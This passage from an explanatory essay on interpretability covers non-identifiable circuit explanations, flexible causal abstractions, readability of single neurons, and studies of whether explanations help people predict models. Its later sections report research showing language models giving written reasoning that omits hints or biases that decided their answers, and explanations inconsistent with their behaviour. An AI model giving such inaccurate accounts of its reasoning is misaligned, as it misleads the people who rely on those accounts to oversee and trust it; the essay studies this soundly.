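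Patches of this kind did not single out one explanation of the network that Méloux and colleagues studied. They tried two candidate algorithms for XOR, and 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the neurons passed every such test, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful matches from 8 to 3,700.

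These totals count the same algorithm again whenever it appears in different neurons, so they overstate the number of different algorithms. XOR is also a simple task, with only four possible inputs apart from some added noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, they found fewer explanations, though going beyond four gates made no clear further difference. A language model has to do far more with each neuron, which might reduce the number of explanations further, but it also has far more neurons in which to find them.

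### When any translation is allowed

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, a researcher needs a translation between the network's activity and the algorithm's intermediate values. A successful match, called a causal abstraction, requires that changing a value in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network. Most researchers allow only linear translations, in which each value corresponds to particular directions in the activity.

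Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm for a given task if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complex. Suppose a network with random weights produces a different pattern of activity for each input. A sufficiently flexible translation can recover the input from the pattern and compute the algorithm's intermediate values from it. When a researcher changes one of those values, the translation can map the change to a pattern that produces the required output. A match found this way is therefore not evidence that the network itself carries out the algorithm.

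Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with a task in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". They used flexible translations to match language models with random weights to an algorithm for the task. The match was 100% accurate under patching, even though these models could not do the task.

As training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the translation may therefore be more informative than whether one exists. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Allowing only linear translations avoids the trivial matches but misses anything a network encodes nonlinearly, and there is good evidence that some networks encode information this way.

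### Four ways an explanation can fail

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. If someone runs 1,000 tests when there is nothing to find, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will give one.

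*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares this to the explanations that methods produce for random networks, and distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error means that a result depends on chance, such as the choice of examples or the random seed. The salmon is a case of this.
- Misspecification means that none of the explanations under consideration fits well. Fitting a straight line to multiplication has this problem.
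- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the XOR network.
- A claim mismatch means that researchers measure one thing and claim another, for instance when they take a successful probe as evidence that the network computes a concept.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models can expose many claim mismatches. Non-identifiability is harder to fix, and the remedy depends on its source. One source is underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, as when many different probes fit the same examples. Researchers can reduce it by allowing only simpler explanations. Another source is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone.

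Suppose a network copies its input $X$ to two neurons, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only $A$ reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only $B$. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between them. But if a researcher sets $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the output becomes 1, which rules out the circuit with only $B$. Doing the same with $B$ rules out the circuit with only $A$, leaving the explanation with both neurons. More interventions can therefore identify the correct explanation here, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will be enough.

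Under the proposed reporting standard, researchers should state which behaviour they are explaining, which questions the explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors. They should report those errors, the uncertainty and a comparison with null models. If several explanations fit, they should report all of them. In the example above, a researcher who tested only ordinary inputs should report that either neuron is enough, not that the network uses $A$.

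Much of this takes little compute. With 20 random networks, $p$ can be as low as 1/21, or 0.048. The standard does not apply to exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses, not test them. Researchers can still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, though readers can at least see which questions they chose.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had similarly asked researchers to say in advance which result would count against a claim. They thought that attractive pictures made people less careful about this. In one of their examples, a neuron responds to images of random static, but a program that searches for the image that activates it most produces a plain grey square. Someone might wrongly conclude that the neuron detects grey squares and ignores static, but that claim is specific enough for one test with static to refute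 it. A null model tests a whole method in the same way.

### Neurons with one main job

Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because they thought single neurons were too hard to understand. In 2023, the Transformer Circuits Thread gave the example of a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that this view of single neurons was mostly mistaken.

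Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He also trained a new version of an old image network, using a more modern design but the same size and training data. In the last layer, almost none of the original network's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of the new version's were.

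The estimate depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Cammarata regards this as an extension of the neuron's original job. But if an analyst accepts connections this loose, very few neurons will seem to have unrelated jobs. One could check this by giving the same analyst random groups of passages and counting how often they also seem to share a theme. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and warns against treating the percentages as precise.

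*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, compares neurons with random directions in a model's activity. This comparison can show whether neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Showing that neurons' readability comes from training would also require a comparison with a network that has random weights.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellows programme, studied both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons contribute to its output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model seems to have two unrelated functions if judged by its inputs, because it activates for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the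 author of the fourth Gospel. But it has the same effect on the output in both cases, which is to promote the word "John".

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that changing neurons steers a model about as well as specially trained methods do. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

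This is good evidence that neurons are more readable than most researchers had thought, and it fits the earlier finding by Arora and colleagues about circuits of neurons. However, studying neurons does not solve non-identifiability, because the 85 circuits in the XOR network were also made of neurons.

### Whether readable parts add up to a readable rule

The number of parts is one obstacle to understanding a whole network. Goodfire tested a Qwen model that uses only some of its neurons for each token (a word or part of a word). When researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons selected in each layer, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In a 40-layer model, that would still leave 12,800 neurons to consider for every token.

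inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Bushnaq's estimate is also a reason not to dismiss a small rise in loss, because it can correspond to a large loss of ability. Autoencoder features are hardly easier to survey. The Transformer Circuits Thread reported in 2026 that even a short transcript can activate thousands to millions of them, many of which concern uninteresting matters such as syntax.

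Even a small number of readable neurons may not amount to a rule. The earlier model that joins stored squares with straight lines could be built as a network with one neuron for each of its 50 line segments and one more for inputs above 5. Each neuron would have one job. For example, one would be active only for inputs between 2.0 and 2.1 and would make the output rise with a slope of 4.1. The network would be fully readable, yet it would work by interpolation and contain no rule for squaring. Cammarata's estimate is therefore compatible with the views of both Hasson and colleagues and Elton about deep networks.

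A network can also follow a simple rule that its individual neurons don't reveal. In the clock-addition network, a single neuron's output follows a wave that means little by itself, but the network as a whole follows a rule that can be written in three lines. Researchers found the rule by working out how the neurons combine, not by labelling them one at a time.

A complete list of the 51 neurons in the squares network would still be a faithful mechanistic explanation, and it would correctly predict an output of 25 for an input of 10. But testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers took up this work partly to predict what models will do in unfamiliar situations, and they can rarely inspect every neuron. Someone who examined only the neurons for inputs between 2 and 3 could describe each one correctly, notice that together they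 trace the curve of $x^2$, and wrongly predict 100 for an input of 10.

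## Whether explanations help anyone predict the model

Anyone can check a prediction of a model's output by running the model, so researchers can test an explanation without agreeing on what would make it faithful. They ask people to predict the model's outputs with and without the explanation, and compare how often the predictions are right. A model is simulatable to the extent that people can predict its outputs. The result depends on the test inputs as well as the explanation. For example, if a network squares its input only between 0 and 5, the explanation "it squares its input" would pass a test that used only inputs in that range.

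### People who read explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output, using 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. To avoid making explanations look better than they are, the researchers never showed the explanation for the input being tested, and they chose inputs so that the model was wrong half the time. Otherwise, students could have read the answer from the explanation, since a LIME explanation, for example, includes the model's predicted probability. They could also have done well by working out the correct label themselves, because an accurate model usually agrees with it.

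In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and made the predictions again. In the other version, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited copy of the input, and predicted the output for the copy. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

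One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Of five kinds of explanation, only LIME on the personal records clearly helped across both versions of the test. It raised people's accuracy at predicting the model by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%, but added only 1 point on film reviews. Explanations from a prototype network also raised accuracy on edited inputs by nearly 10 points, although Elton cited the study as finding no improvement other than LIME's on the personal records. The prototype network's explanations, like the bird classifier's, were not post-hoc.

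Neither result is very secure. Hase and Bansal reported 20 such comparisons, and about one would have passed the usual statistical threshold by chance if no explanation helped. The margins of error were around 10 points either way, so the study also does not show that the other methods are useless.

One of their examples shows how an explanation can be true without helping people predict the model. The model rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The explanation from one method was that the word "bittersweet" was enough to make this rating very likely. When "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", the rating became negative. Students could not have predicted this from the explanation, because it only applied to reviews containing "bittersweet".

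Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Their ratings did not predict whether they would be right about the model, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against using human ratings to test faithfulness.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger test with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants saw 15 photographs in three batches, each photograph with the network's label. Most participants also saw a heat map with each photograph. After every batch, they predicted the network's labels for seven new photographs without maps. One control group saw maps that a separate program produced without using the network, in case seeing any map made people pay more attention.

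The table gives accuracy relative to that of people who saw no maps, averaged over the three batches. A value of 1 means the maps made no difference.

| Task | Best attribution method | Maps made without the network |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a network that relied on the background | 1.34 (GradCAM) | 0.95 |
| Two families of leaves that look alike to non-experts | 1.13 (gradient map and SmoothGrad) | 1.02 |
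| Kit fox or red fox, with half of the network's labels wrong | 1.00 (gradient map) | 0.94 |

Heat maps clearly helped on the first two tasks and not on the third. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows which parts of an image influenced the network but not which properties of those parts mattered. If a map highlights snow behind a wolf, the viewer can guess that the network used the snow, but if it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know what about the ears mattered.

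They also found that methods with higher faithfulness scores were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less. But they measured faithfulness by deleting highlighted pixels without retraining the network, which Hooker and colleagues had shown can be misleading, so the result does not show that faithfulness is unimportant.

Doctors can see a model's output, so they don't usually need to predict it, but they do need to recognise when not to follow it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image-based explanations help with this. Clinicians from 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. *The Hospitalist* reports that 226 clinicians received a model's predictions with explanations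 and 231 received them without.

With an ordinary model and explanations, the clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without any AI, but that gain includes the benefit of the predictions themselves, so it does not measure what the explanations added. When the predictions came from a systematically biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points. Jabbour and colleagues found that adding explanations did not prevent this harm, although a hospital would most want explanations to help when the model is wrong. These were written cases in a survey, and a doctor at the bedside might have more chances to notice an error.

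### Elton's self-explaining model

Elton did not expect explanations from outside the model to solve this problem, and proposed networks that explain every decision they make, as people do. Two existing networks seemed to do this already. They judged whether a nodule in a lung scan was cancerous and also scored visual features relevant to diagnosis, such as its roundness. Their designers took these scores to explain the diagnosis because the two outputs shared the network's early layers. Elton objected that nobody had shown the scores had anything to do with the diagnosis.

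Elton proposed measuring this at the layer where the two outputs separate. Let $L_1,\dots,L_N$ be the activity of the units in that layer, $D$ the diagnosis and $A$ one of the scored features. The relatedness score is

$$R(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{MI}(L_i,D)\,\mathrm{MI}(L_i,A)$$

Mutual information (MI) is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two yes-or-no quantities that are each "yes" half the time, it is 0 bits if they are unrelated and 1 bit if one determines the other. A unit therefore adds to the score only if its activity gives information about both the diagnosis and the feature.

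But a high score does not show that the diagnosis depends on what the explanation reports. Suppose half of all nodules are round, and the layer has two units that both switch on for round nodules. The diagnosis depends only on the first unit, and the explanation depends only on the second. Each unit determines both outputs on ordinary scans, so the score is $1\times1+1\times1=2$, the highest possible with two units. Now suppose a researcher scans a round nodule and interferes with the units:

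| First unit | Second unit | Diagnosis | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Benign | "Round" |
| On | Switched off | Benign | "Not round" |
| Switched off | On | Cancerous | "Round" |

Switching off the second unit changes the explanation but not the diagnosis. Neither the score nor a successful probe can be used to detect this, because both measure only how quantities vary together on ordinary scans.

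The score can also be zero for an explanation that depends on the same units as the diagnosis. Suppose each of two units is on half the time, independently of the other, and the diagnosis and the explanation are both "yes" when exactly one unit is on. Neither unit alone carries any information about either output, so $R$ is 0, although the outputs always agree. In both examples, researchers could find out whether the diagnosis and the explanation depend on the same units by changing the units and checking whether the two outputs change together.

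As a second check, Elton suggested training a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the listed features alone. If a flexible model is less accurate than the network, the network is probably using something else as well. Equal accuracy would prove little, because roundness predicts the diagnosis perfectly in the two-unit example.

Elton also wanted the network to output uncertainty estimates for both the decision and the explanation. One way to get these is to run the network many times with random units switched off and measure how much the outputs vary. This would catch an explanation that keeps changing, but an explanation can stay the same across runs and still be wrong about how the network reached its decision.

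The last part of the proposal was a warning light for inputs unlike the training data. Elton's example was a light that comes on when an input falls outside the convex hull of the training inputs, after they are all compressed to fewer dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues found that without compression, nearly every new photograph is outside the hull, so the light would almost always be on. Distance from the nearest training example would probably be a better trigger, since it predicted errors better in Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments. A good warning light would address Elton's worry about extrapolation even if the explanations were poor.

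### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can now explain almost any answer in words. Earlier networks also wrote explanations, but their mistakes were easy to expose. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, collected about 570,000 explanations written by people and trained networks on them. She then showed that such a network could contradict itself, for example by explaining one answer by saying that there was a dog in an image and another by saying that there was no dog in the same image.

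In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the correct choice was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and defended it with plausible arguments that did not mention the pattern. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, credit this work with drawing wide attention to the problem of explanations that omit what influenced the answer.

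In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

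These rates show that someone who reads a model's reasoning can easily miss what decided the answer. They don't measure how often explanations are false in ordinary use, because the researchers had added an influence that the models might leave out of their explanations. Mayne and colleagues point out that such tests become less informative as models get better at ignoring hints.

Katie Matton and colleagues (2025) changed whole concepts in a question instead of adding hints. Mayne and colleagues report that this study found models less faithful on ethical questions and larger models no better. When Mayne and colleagues tried the method on breast cancer records, they got patient descriptions that made no medical sense, so they took their own test cases from real data.

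They asked 18 language models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had the models explain their answers. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted each model's answer about a second patient from the same dataset, who differed in at most two recorded features. The measure was the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanations}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

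If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors. In the experiment, they removed between 11% and 37% of the errors for each of the 18 models. The average reduction ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

For about 5% to 15% of the explanations, all five predictors predicted the model's behavior incorrectly. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight into four men and swerving into four women. It continued straight and explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

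Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one written by a different model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the strongest models in each family, the replacements removed 28% to 33% of the predictor's errors, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, though such knowledge would account for only a small part of the benefit.

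### People and their substitutes

Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well as language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer to it and a changed version of the question. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed version, first without seeing GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which may be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

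That combination is bad for anyone who relies on explanations to decide when to trust a model. The study was small and used an old model, so newer explanations may help people more. But language models gained far more in Hong and Roth's tests than the volunteers did, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions the volunteers answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Results from language models are therefore a poor guide to how much people would gain.

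A language model may also make little use of the explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could predict a text classifier's labels, on texts where the classifier was wrong half the time. Given only the class names, without examples or explanations, the language models predicted the classifier's label more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Choosing the true label every time would score 50%, so they must have predicted the classifier's wrong label on at least 40% of the texts it misclassified.

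Adding explanations only slightly changed participants' predictions of the model's output. In one task, the classifier had to identify people's jobs from short biographies. One method's explanation of "dentist" listed teeth and dental degrees, and another's listed scholarship and professors, yet participants' average score was the same with both methods.

Some researchers hide the class names so that the language model has to learn from the explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They wrote explanations that only named the hidden class, such as "surgeon" for Class 0. These explanations beat every real method tested, although they contained nothing about how the classifier chose a class.

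These findings do not overturn the result from Mayne and colleagues, who compared each predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. The predictor's prior knowledge therefore cannot account for the gain in accuracy, though it may have made the gain smaller if predictors relied on it and ignored useful explanations.

### Training models to give better explanations

Hase and Potts trained a model by rewarding it when a second model could use its written reasoning to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In one version, they changed the question by removing a hint. If the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, the first model rewrote it to state the hint's influence and was then trained on the rewrite. They penalised the model only for misreporting whether it had followed a hint, not for following one.

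This worked well for hints. They scored the second model by

$$\sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers detected}\times\text{share of uninfluenced answers cleared}}$$

so it could not do well by always suspecting a hint or never suspecting one. Training improved the score by about 35 percentage points. For more ordinary changes, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, training improved accuracy by only about 2 points. It also did not help when a hint argued against an option instead of for one. The model may therefore have learned to report one kind of influence, not to describe its reasoning more accurately in general.

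*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour that turned up in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma 3 read some code and wrongly claimed, in 26 of 30 attempts, that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. When an automated investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. The investigator concluded that the names had misled the model. The experiment is good evidence for this behavioural explanation.

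Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such investigations into questions about whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 answered them first from the conversation alone and then with one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools often detected both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For one tool, the connection appeared in the output in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit made a difference.

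This result is disappointing for methods meant to reveal what a model is doing. But Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read the model's activity, because intervening would have come close to running the experiment and revealing the answer. The result is therefore not evidence against methods that intervene, such as activation patching and circuit tracing.

They also trained models to answer these questions about their own behaviour. The models became much better at it, even for kinds of conversation absent from their training, and also at recognising whether a hint had changed their answer. However, they were only about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, which was given only the conversation. When two small models were each trained on the other's behaviour, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Unlike the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, this one showed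 no sign that a model has special information about itself.

Training models to write explanations in their own words had mixed results. A large model improved from 59% to 68% at saying when a hint had decided its answer, but a small one did not improve. On other questions, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

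### Right predictions from a wrong account

Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 still predicts its sums, and a false explanation of a decision can succeed in the same way. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone from certain postcodes and refuses everyone else, but its explanation is that it approves people who earn more than $40,000. Among 100 applicants, the numbers are as follows:

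| | Approved postcode | Other postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Earns more than $40,000 | 45 | 5 |
| Earns less | 5 | 45 |

The model does not use income, but someone who believes the explanation that it does will still predict 90 of the 100 decisions correctly. Someone who knows only that the model approves half of all applicants will get about 50 right. By the measure Mayne and colleagues used, the explanation removes 80% of the errors.

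A language model's training data includes a great deal about why lenders refuse people, so the model could easily give a reason that usually goes with the decision, even if it has no access to how the decision was made. This would also explain why explanations from unrelated models help predict a model's behavior nearly as much as its own explanations do.

The choice of test cases determines whether a simulatability test can expose the false explanation. Real applicants make the test realistic, but income predicts the wrong decision for only 10 of these 100. Changing only an applicant's income would expose the explanation, because the decision would never change. This difference matters most to the people the model refuses. An applicant from the wrong postcode who believes the explanation might spend a year finding a better-paid job, then reapply and be refused again.
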